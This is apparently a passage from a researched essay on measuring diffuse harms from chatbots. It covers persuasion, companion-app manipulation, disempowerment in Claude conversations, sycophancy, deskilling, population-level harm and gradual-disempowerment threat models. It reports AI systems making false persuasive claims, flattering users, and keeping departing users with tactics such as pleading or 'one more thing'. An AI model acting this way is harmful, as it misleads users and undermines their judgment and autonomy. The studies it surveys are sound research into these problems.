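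The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both projects, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The false claims probably appear because a model that has to keep producing claims runs out of good ones. In Lin's experiments, the chatbots made some false claims despite instructions to stick to the facts, and those supporting right-leaning candidates made more of them.

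None of DeepMind's eight tactics covers simply stating a false statistic. If chatbots persuade people mainly through factual claims, a count of guilt trips and false deadlines will miss much of what changes people's minds, including false claims. This may be one reason the count predicted success so poorly.

### When a changed opinion is a harm

Changing someone's opinion is not in itself a harm. Democracies depend on persuasion, as Argyle writes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, and voters are supposed to change their minds when they hear a better argument. Some persuasion makes people's beliefs more accurate. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) gives an example in its title and cites earlier work in which facts weakened belief in conspiracy theories. A test that counted every change of mind as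 harm would fail a chatbot for correcting a mistake.

Most of the 707 issues in the British experiments have no agreed right answer, so an evaluator can't tell from someone's final opinion whether the conversation did them any good. It is more useful to look at how they reached that opinion. Suppose a woman turns against a new railway after a chatbot makes ten false claims about its cost. Her new opinion may be reasonable, but she based it on false information. If learning the truth would change her mind back, the chatbot has misled her on a point that mattered to her decision.

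It is less clear that the chatbot manipulated her. Deception has to be deliberate, and a model may produce a false figure without any real intention. The person who told it to be as persuasive as possible may not have wanted it to make false claims. An evaluator who reports only deliberate manipulation would leave her case out, so it makes sense to measure accuracy separately.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

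When users tell a companion app that they are leaving, an evaluator can be fairly sure what they want. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers checked the replies to the goodbyes for emotional manipulation.

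"Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" reports manipulative tactics in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies to users saying goodbye, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. The average across these five apps was 37.4%, which excludes a sixth, the wellness app Flourish, that never used these tactics. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies pleaded with the user, hinted at news the companion had not yet shared, or described physically holding the user back. Some of the apps host characters written by users, so a possessive reply may have come from a character designed to be possessive.

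To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes, send a goodbye and receive one of six replies. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When the companion said it had "one more thing" to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. A reply that begged them not to go kept them for 42 seconds, and one that described grabbing their arm kept them for 63.

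The "one more thing" reply kept people in the conversation by making them curious, while the other manipulative replies tended to make them angry enough to write back. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. About three quarters of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it. For example, one person whose companion had grabbed them by the arm in the chat offered to come back after 8 p.m.

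An extra 80 seconds is a trivial loss, so any harm here is almost entirely process harm. Even that is debatable for the mildest tactic, because friends often say "one more thing" too. The phrase becomes manipulative if the companion has nothing to say and uses it to keep someone who wants to leave. The researchers also told participants when to say goodbye, so the experiment is weak evidence that these replies can override a real wish to leave.

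In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 for a neutral reply, 74 for the grabbed arm, 70 for the begging and 43 for "one more thing". The difference between "one more thing" and the neutral reply was not significant, although readers did recognize "one more thing" as more manipulative. It was also the most effective tactic, and fear of losing customers gives companies no reason to drop it, though it might persuade them to drop the cruder ones.

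### Tests without volunteers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many evaluators use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with rules for scoring a model's replies. *DarkBench* (2025) tests for "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer users into doing things they did not mean to do. Akbulut and colleagues describe it as scoring single replies for patterns such as sycophancy and attempts to retain users.

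A developer can run such a test before release, as often as it likes, without exposing anyone to manipulation. The results show whether a model produces a given pattern and whether a new version does so more often than the last. They cannot show whether the pattern succeeds in manipulating anyone, because that depends on the person as well as the message. The results also depend on the choice of patterns, and *DarkBench* warns that its definitions may reflect its creators' biases. It also warns that someone could use the benchmark to train a more manipulative model.

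Some newer benchmarks have a second AI play the user, which allows for longer conversations. DeepMind's researchers tried this alongside their human studies and found far more manipulation in the simulated conversations. The model told to manipulate used at least one tactic in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users, compared with 30.3% of its replies to real people. For the model given only a goal, the shares were 22.3% and 8.8%. The simulations ranked the two conditions correctly but would have been a poor guide to the actual rates.

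The simulations also included a model instructed only to help the user reach a decision, and it used a manipulative tactic in 1.9% of its replies. This is fairly reassuring about everyday advice, but less so about chatbots that companies deploy to sell things or win votes, because those are given a goal.

The audit of companion apps also involved no volunteers, because GPT-4o played every user. It showed that five apps used manipulative goodbyes and one did not. But an evaluator who had only the audit would probably have worried most about the tactic that the apps used most often, telling users that they were leaving too soon. In the experiment, that tactic kept people for 43 seconds, less than half as long as "one more thing" replies, which made up only 16% of the manipulative goodbyes in the audit.

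## Evidence on distorted beliefs, deferred judgment and lost skills

"Epistemic erosion" is a loose name for the worry that AI makes people worse at knowing things and thinking for themselves. It covers three changes that researchers can measure. People may form false beliefs, or hold doubtful ones too confidently. They may let the AI make judgments they would otherwise make themselves. And they may lose a skill, or never learn it, because the AI does the work.

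Distorted beliefs, deferred judgment and lost skills can each occur without the others. A student who lets a chatbot write his code may not learn to program, but he may not come to believe anything false either. A woman whose chatbot has convinced her that her neighbours are spying on her may still be as good at her job as ever. Ruth, the invented user who lets a chatbot make her decisions, has deferred her judgment, but her beliefs may be as accurate as before, and she may still be able to decide well on her own. Researchers can find signs of false beliefs and deferred judgment in conversations with the AI, but they can usually detect a lost skill only by testing people without it.

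### Disempowerment potential in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of beliefs and delegation, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not truly her own, or her actions do not fit her values. They use "values" to mean deep principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing preferences.

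One example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It could pressure her into ranking economic growth above wildlife when that doesn't reflect her values. Or she could ask it to draft a public comment and submit the draft without noticing that it misstates her position.

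A conversation has disempowerment potential if it risks moving the user in one of these directions. The researchers rated this risk on four levels, separately for beliefs, value judgments and actions. The table lists the levels in paraphrase, with approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Level | Beliefs | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude is accurate and corrects the user's mistakes | Claude helps users work out their own values | Users stay in control, or the task is minor or technical |
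| Mild | Claude flatters the user or lets a small error pass (1 in 60) | The user occasionally asks what Claude thinks is right (1 in 70) | The user asks for direction on minor decisions (1 in 50) |
| Moderate | Claude endorses a questionable belief (1 in 245) | The user regularly lets Claude rule on right and wrong (1 in 210) | The user hands over some significant decisions (1 in 113) |
| Severe | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information (1 in 1,300) | The user systematically relies on Claude for moral judgment (1 in 2,100) | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life (1 in 6,000) |

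Language models rated the conversations, which protected users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, first discarded conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones. It also discarded those in which the user had malicious aims, because the researchers did not think Claude should empower such users. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 and checked them for four "amplifying factors": the user's treatment of Claude as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a personal crisis. Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations with these factors.

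To check the ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus's ratings matched the person's 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easy, because a rater who answered "mild" every time would do so for everything except the severe cases. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, Haiku discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and a larger share of the mild ones.

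### Rare severe cases and common mild ones

The study's best-known figure is for severe reality distortion potential, which Opus found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to 1% of the 110,233 conversations it read, that would produce about 1,100 false cases. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate of 1%, so the true figure could be much lower. It could also be somewhat higher, since Haiku discarded some real cases.

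Mild cases were about 20 to 120 times as common as severe ones, depending on the type. Many of them are probably not harmful. For example, the mild level for actions includes asking "should I send this now?", which people often ask their friends.

Distorted actions were the most common type at the mild and moderate levels but the least common at the severe level. This may be because a severe rating requires the user to hand over many decisions in different parts of life, and the researchers saw only one conversation at a time. They would miss someone like Ruth if she started a new conversation for each decision.

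The risk also depends on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture, and under 1% for software. (A chart in Anthropic's summary gives slightly higher rates, such as 9.5% for relationships.) Software came up in about 40% of all conversations, which partly explains the low overall rates. A chatbot used mainly for personal advice could have much higher rates.

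### From potential to harm

The researchers measured disempowerment potential because a transcript seldom contains what they would need to know to establish harm, such as the user's values, whether her partner really is manipulative, or what she did after closing the app. They compare Claude's position to that of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to drugs and shapes much of what she understands about her own health. That power creates disempowerment potential, but whether it harms the patient depends on how the doctor behaves.

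Transcripts of 0.048% of conversations contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and some of these users had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, there were signs that the user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, which they regretted. Signs of false beliefs appeared in roughly one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and signs of actions against the user's values appeared in roughly one in fifty of those with the same potential to distort actions. The researchers found no such signs for value judgments.

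Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. That is plausible, but Opus made these ratings too, and the researchers had only a handful of clear examples to check them against. Regret is also an imperfect sign of harm, since people sometimes regret sending a message they needed to send.

A clinical threshold might cover some of the people with false beliefs, whose conversations resemble the AI-related delusions psychiatrists have described, but it would not cover someone who sent her sister a cold message in words she would never have chosen herself.

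In these conversations, Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing with what they already thought, and it rarely made things up. Users asked whether they were wrong or what they should do, and they accepted Claude's answer. In most of the conversations, Claude was not steering them toward a goal of its own. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient.

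The researchers acknowledge that handing over a judgment isn't always bad for people. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to let someone else decide. The researchers also cite a randomized trial of personal advice from AI by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), which found no lasting benefit from the advice and no lasting damage to wellbeing. An evaluator who wants to count delegation as an outcome harm therefore needs evidence of some other loss, such as worse decisions or a weaker ability to make them.

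### What users and preference models reward

Sharma and colleagues applied the same disempowerment ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still believed them.

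Users may like these conversations because Claude agrees with them, but there are less worrying explanations. A ready-to-send message is useful, and someone who asks for a decision may be annoyed by questions about her values. The researchers also don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

In the same feedback data, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released its Claude 4 models. The rate also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward personal conversations can't be the whole explanation. But the people who leave feedback may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users complain about them, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the remaining feedback.

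Ratings matter partly because developers use them in training. Many train a preference model to predict which of two replies people would prefer, then use its scores as a reward for the chatbot. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They created 360 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply, for example because the user asked for a moral verdict, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then selected the reply that the preference model scored highest from increasingly large sets of these replies. As the sets grew, disempowering replies should be selected more often if the model tended to score them higher than other replies, and less often if it tended to score them lower.

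The share barely moved in either direction. Training on this preference model probably wouldn't make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't solve it. The test was fairly crude, because the grading model sometimes treated identical advice differently if one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". Raw user ratings look riskier as a reward than this preference model. OpenAI had added a signal based on such ratings to the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

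### Experiments on sycophantic advice

Experiments, unlike conversation logs, can establish that an AI's agreement changes what people think. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

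The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, on scales from 1 to 7.

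In the imagined quarrels, people who read the sycophantic reply rated themselves 1.5 to 2 points more in the right and were 1 to 1.5 points less willing to make amends. The effects were smaller for real quarrels, at 1 point and 0.5 points, presumably because people know more about their own quarrels and have already made up their minds. Participants also wrote to the other person. Half of those who got a sycophantic reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

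Sycophantic replies changed people's judgment even when they knew the advice came from an AI. In one experiment, researchers told half the participants that a human had written the reply. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but sycophancy changed their judgment about equally in both groups. Making the tone warmer or more mechanical made no significant difference to their judgment. People rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and were about 13% more willing to return to a sycophantic chatbot. They also trusted it more, and some described it as objective or fair.

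The experiments compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that disapproved, with no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. The researchers explain that participants tended to read "neutral" replies as agreement. This is a reasonable defence, but it leaves unknown how large an effect sycophancy has on its own.

The third experiment, which used real conflicts, shows that a chatbot can raise people's confidence without giving them good grounds for it. It does not show that their beliefs became less accurate, because nobody checked who was actually in the wrong. A woman whose partner bullies her, for example, may be right to feel surer of herself and not to apologize. The evidence that beliefs became less accurate comes from the imagined quarrels, where there was at least a majority verdict to compare with. Cheng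 and colleagues also did not track whether participants made up with anyone.

Even with these limitations, this is some of the best evidence of harm below the usual thresholds. The participants were ordinary adults, and one conversation was enough to affect them. The likely harm is that someone never apologizes, which would not show up in a diagnosis, casualty count or lawsuit.

### Learning mathematics and learning to code

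The best-designed studies of skill compare people who learn with AI and people who learn without it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those with only books and notes, and students with the hint version did 127% better. In a later exam without AI, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the books-and-notes group, while the hint group scored about the same as the books-and-notes group.

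This trial measured learning separately from performance with help, which ordinary coursework marks do not do. A teacher who saw only the practice problems would have judged both chatbots a great success. The trial also shows that the damage depends on how the chatbot responds, since one of the two versions built on the same model did no measurable harm.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which reports an Anthropic trial, found something similar among adults. The trial involved 52 programmers, most of them junior, who were learning Trio, a Python library unfamiliar to them. Half could use an AI assistant for two coding tasks, and then everyone took a quiz. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score, though news reports often describe it as a 17% difference. It was widest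 on questions about finding and fixing errors. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reported that those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. However, the researchers did not assign people to use it in these ways. Programmers who ask for explanations may be more eager to learn, and they might have done well without any assistant.

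Both trials measured people's failure to learn new skills, not the loss of skills they already had. The coding trial also had few participants and tested them straight after the tasks, so the gap could shrink or grow with months of practice. Studies of real working habits are longer but can't isolate causes as well. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that cohorts of learners practise differently, but its authors say that their field data do not establish AI as the reason, and they rely on Shen and Tamkin's trial for causal evidence.

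### Colonoscopy before and after AI

To find out whether experts lose a skill when they use AI, researchers have to test people who had the skill before they started using it. The best-known attempt concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had 28 years' experience on average, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop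 of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may search less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each search took. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per patient as before.

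The results with the AI switched on are also puzzling. Doctors then found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. Earlier trials found that this kind of AI raises detection by about eight percentage points on average, so something may have lowered detection for everyone. The data also fit the explanation Budzyń and colleagues suggest, that the AI was making up for part of a skill the doctors had lost, and that earlier trials may have exaggerated its benefits for the same reason.

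A newer Norwegian study found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after, but the increase from before to after almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy.

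This study was longer and planned in advance, but it was not randomized, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the final phase. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

The two studies may also have measured different things. The Polish doctors kept switching between days with AI and days without it, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made them less focused when it was off. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the Polish decline was a lapse in attention, it may disappear when doctors know they are working without AI again.

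Other colonoscopy research is more reassuring, though no stronger. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later work, but the study included only six people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The claim that AI is already making doctors worse at their jobs therefore rests mostly on that study's data from three months at four clinics.

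### Surveys and brain recordings

Chalkidis and Søgaard claim more broadly that research indicates relying on AI too much raises the risk of cognitive decline, or "brainrot". The surveys and brain recordings people often cite for such claims are weaker evidence than the trials. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task. But people are poor judges of how hard they are thinking, and checking less may be sensible when the AI is good at the task.

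In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people using electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical signals through the scalp. Some wrote essays with ChatGPT, some with a search engine and some with neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and many of them could not quote from an essay they had just finished. The poor recall is to be expected, since they had not written the text themselves. Weaker brain activity during a task also isn't evidence of lasting damage, just as doing less arithmetic while using a calculator isn't. To test for lasting effects, the researchers asked people who had used ChatGPT to write without it in a later session, but only 18 participants from all the groups came back.

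### When losing a skill does no harm

People can lose many skills without being worse off. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but reaches the same places with GPS. They count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to her or to act on her values.

Feinberg defines harm as a setback to a person's interests, which gives a similar answer in most cases. A commuter has no stake in navigating by the stars, but losing that skill would set back one of the interests of an amateur sailor who loves using it, even if GPS never failed.

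A skill can also matter as a backup. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam or hack GPS. The Navy needed only some people to have the skill in case the technology failed. Similarly, a doctor who always works with AI may lose little if her unaided skills decline, unless the system breaks down or she moves to a hospital that can't afford one.

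The most worrying skills to lose are those people need to check the AI, so the result on finding errors in code matters more than the average quiz score. A programmer who forgets the syntax of a command can ask the AI for it, but one who can't recognize faulty code can't tell when the AI is wrong. Ruth's judgment is a skill of this kind, since she needs it to notice bad advice. But the evidence on deskilling comes from mathematics, programming and colonoscopy, which are poor guides to how people make decisions about work and family, so we can't tell from it whether she is losing that judgment.

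### Effects on a whole society

The largest claims about epistemic erosion are that AI will narrow a society's range of opinions, lower trust or leave the public knowing less. The evidence for these claims is thin. Sharma and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found AI assistance made people's work more alike. Anderson and colleagues found that different people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with more similar ideas than people who used another creativity tool. Padmakumar and He found that essays written with one language model were less varied than essays written without it. Most of this reduction came from the model's contributions, and the text that writers added themselves was no less varied.

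Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had people write about social media with an assistant that secretly favoured one side. The assistant changed the opinions people expressed in their writing and, according to a survey afterwards, their own views. This shows how one widely used model could push many people in the same direction. It does not show that opinions in any country have become narrower, because participants used the assistant for only one task.

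Evidence on trust is even weaker. Cheng and colleagues found that trust in the chatbot rose, but people who trust chatbots more could trust doctors, courts or one another either more or less. Experiments on conspiracy theories have found that AI can also make beliefs more accurate, so it is uncertain whether AI improves or worsens public knowledge overall.

These questions are hard to study because there is no obvious control group. Chatbots spread through most countries within about three years, while politics, news and social media were also changing. A survey could show that people's views had become more alike since 2022, but to attribute the change to AI, researchers would need to compare similar groups that adopted chatbots at different times, or measure how varied people's opinions are before and after a randomly chosen group gets access.

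## How small harms add up across people and over time

Most harm thresholds apply to one person or one event at a time. A clinician diagnoses a patient, a court looks for an injury to the person suing, and the casualty threshold in California's law on catastrophic risk applies to a single incident. Such tests can be right in every case and still miss a large total harm, because a harm too small to matter in any one case may occur millions of times.

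### Many people at small risk

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose developed this argument for medicine in the 1980s, using Down's syndrome as one example. In the figures he used, a woman in her early forties was about 19 times as likely as a woman under 30 to have a baby with Down's syndrome. But women under 30 had so many more babies that they accounted for 51% of cases, while women of 40 and over accounted for 13%. A programme that tested only women of 40 and over would have missed about seven cases in eight.

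Rose used the term "prevention paradox" to describe how a measure that greatly benefits a population may do very little for each person who takes part. For example, most people who wear a seat belt on a given day don't need it. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* describes an "individualising pull" that draws resources, evaluation and political attention toward people at high risk, because helping them seems more obviously worthwhile.

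Minor depression caused more disability days in North Carolina than major depression did, which also fits Rose's argument. In *Mental disorder and the strategies of prevention*, Rose (1993) estimated from another American survey that up to three quarters of depression-related social disability may occur in people whose scores fall below the threshold for a case. He called the threshold "an operational convenience and not a description of nature", though he accepted that doctors need one to decide whom to treat.

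Most of the harm sometimes falls on people at low risk, but not always. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues used 29 years of follow-up in *How many future dementia cases would be missed* and found that most dementia cases arose among people at normal risk. But targeting a high-risk group can be more efficient when many of the cases arise in that group, as *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* explains. In Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, mild potential to distort beliefs was about 22 times as common as severe potential. The mild conversations would do more harm in total only if each did, on average, more than about one twenty-second as much harm as a severe one, and nobody has measured that.

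Comparing individuals can also make an important cause look weak. In a study of British civil servants described in *Economic and social determinants of disease* (Marmot, 2001), age, smoking and job level explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in lung cancer deaths, because most smokers do not die of lung cancer. Yet 95% of the deaths were among smokers. Similarly, chatbot use might explain little of the variation in loneliness between people and still cause many cases of it.

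Marmot adds that if everyone in a population had smoked the same amount, researchers could not have identified smoking as a cause by comparing its members. They will have the same problem with chatbots if nearly everyone comes to use similar ones.

### A small shift in the average

Rose also thought that the number of people with severe problems depends on the average for the whole population. *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (Rose and Day, 1990) examined data from 52 populations in 32 countries. The correlation between a population's average alcohol intake and its share of heavy drinkers was 0.97. Part of this is arithmetic, since heavy drinkers raise the average. The correlation therefore doesn't prove that persuading moderate drinkers to cut down would reduce heavy drinking.

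A change too small to notice in one person could still push more people over a diagnostic threshold. Suppose, as an invented example, that emotional distress follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that clinicians diagnose a disorder in anyone more than two standard deviations above the mean. About 2.28% of people are then above the threshold. If a chatbot raised every user's distress by 0.1 standard deviations, a user in the middle would move to what used to be the 54th percentile, a change that neither she nor her doctor would be likely to notice. But 2.87% of users would be above the threshold, about a quarter more than before.

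| Assumed shift, in standard deviations | Share above the line | Change in cases among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.28% | None |
| 0.05 worse | 2.56% | 280,000 more |
| 0.1 worse | 2.87% | 600,000 more |
| 0.1 better | 1.79% | 490,000 fewer |

These shifts are assumptions, since nobody has shown that a chatbot moves all its users by 0.1 standard deviations on any such trait. In Kirk and colleagues' trial of friendly and cold chatbots, the confidence interval for emotional health excluded a shift as large as 0.1, but not one of nearly 0.05 in either direction. A shift too small for that trial to detect could therefore add or prevent about a quarter of a million cases among 100 million users.

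The calculation also assumes that everyone gets worse by the same amount. If a random 5% of users got worse by two standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average would still shift by 0.1 standard deviations, but 4.7% of users would be above the line, more than twice as many as before. A developer in that situation might do better to find and protect the vulnerable 5% than to change the product for everyone.

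Counting new cases can also exaggerate the importance of the threshold. If everyone gets worse by 0.1, the 600,000 new cases are people who were already just short of the threshold, and their distress rose no more than anyone else's. They account for 0.6% of the total change. Singling them out for concern requires a reason to think that a little more distress does more damage near the threshold, for example because people there are already close to losing their jobs.

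### Harms that nobody notices

Parfit (1984) argues in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, that an effect can be a harm even if it is too small for anyone to notice. In one of his cases, a thousand wounded men lie in the desert with painful thirst, and a thousand people each have a pint of water. They can pour it into a cart that will share it equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he can't notice once he has had a little water. If unnoticeable benefits didn't count, most of these people would have no reason to give their water, even though they would relieve a great deal of suffering if they all gave it.

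The same reasoning applies to diffuse harm. Parfit's rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988) uses the example of car exhaust in a city like Los Angeles.

Parfit thinks pain can get better or worse by amounts too small for the person in pain to notice. His example is a thirsty man who can't tell the difference between 100 contributions of water and 101, or between 101 and 102, and so on up to 1,000. If pain could change only when the person noticed, no single contribution would make the man's pain less bad. His pain after 1,000 contributions would then be at least as bad as it was after 100, which is plainly false. This is a version of the paradox of the heap.

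Philosophers still disagree about what this implies for each person's choice. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) describes cases where enough people could prevent a serious harm by choosing differently, but no single choice seems to make a difference. One answer, in the blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), is that either each contribution makes a very small difference or a few contributions trigger large ones. If every hundredth driver triggers an asthma attack, for example, each driver has a 1% chance of triggering one, and the expected harm is the same as if each had caused a hundredth of an attack.

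Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agrees that slight harms to many people count, but criticizes Parfit's unrealistic examples and his treatment of causes and responsibility. Harms from a chatbot are no easier to trace to their cause than harms from car exhaust, but responsibility for them is simpler. One company decides to release an update to 100 million people, so it can't excuse itself by saying that its own contribution makes no difference.

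In Parfit's examples, all the small contributions reach the same people, who end up in serious pain or free of it. His argument therefore fits someone like Ruth, the invented user who lets a chatbot make her decisions, better than it fits 100 million people who each waste ten seconds. Hundreds of pieces of advice could leave Ruth with much weaker judgment, even if no single piece weakened it noticeably. The argument applies to the 100 million people only if trivial losses to different people can add up to something serious. Parfit believes they can, but many people doubt that any number of mild headaches could be as bad as one death.

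### From damaged institutions to catastrophe

Small harms may also build up in the institutions that everyone depends on. An existential catastrophe is one that causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, says that discussions of AI usually treat such a catastrophe as "decisive", or caused by a single abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. She proposes that it could instead be "accumulative", with many smaller disruptions gradually weakening society until it collapses after an event it could once have survived. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission is minor but their combined effect may be irreversible.

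Her main example is a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate.

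This is a thought experiment, with no estimate of how likely any of it is, but it shows why tests for catastrophes and tests for smaller harms can complement each other. OpenAI already tests whether its models could carry out a serious cyberattack, but the damage from an attack would depend partly on how well society was working beforehand. The theory is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows how much damage is too much. Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system, but she leaves the thresholds for action to future work.

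In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that a catastrophe might develop slowly, without a triggering event. They say economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply, companies that kept humans in charge would lose out to those that didn't. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to their citizens.

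"Disempowerment" here differs from the "disempowerment potential" that Anthropic measured in conversations with Claude. A woman could use a chatbot that never flattered or misled her and still lose her influence because no employer needed her work. She might even become richer, since Kulveit and colleagues think the economy could grow quickly while people's share of economic power shrank. A test for injuries to her or bad replies from her chatbot would not detect her loss of influence.

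Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may not make people better off the way earlier technology usually has. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to do more complex ones, but AI may take over those too. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people would organize in time to stop AI from replacing them. Companies that profited from replacing workers could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more workers.

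The argument depends on AI replacing most human labour, not just changing it. Labour's share of US income has stayed stable for over a century, through several waves of automation. This stability is some evidence against the prediction, though earlier machines couldn't do most kinds of mental work. A lasting fall in labour's share would be an early sign that Kulveit and colleagues were right.

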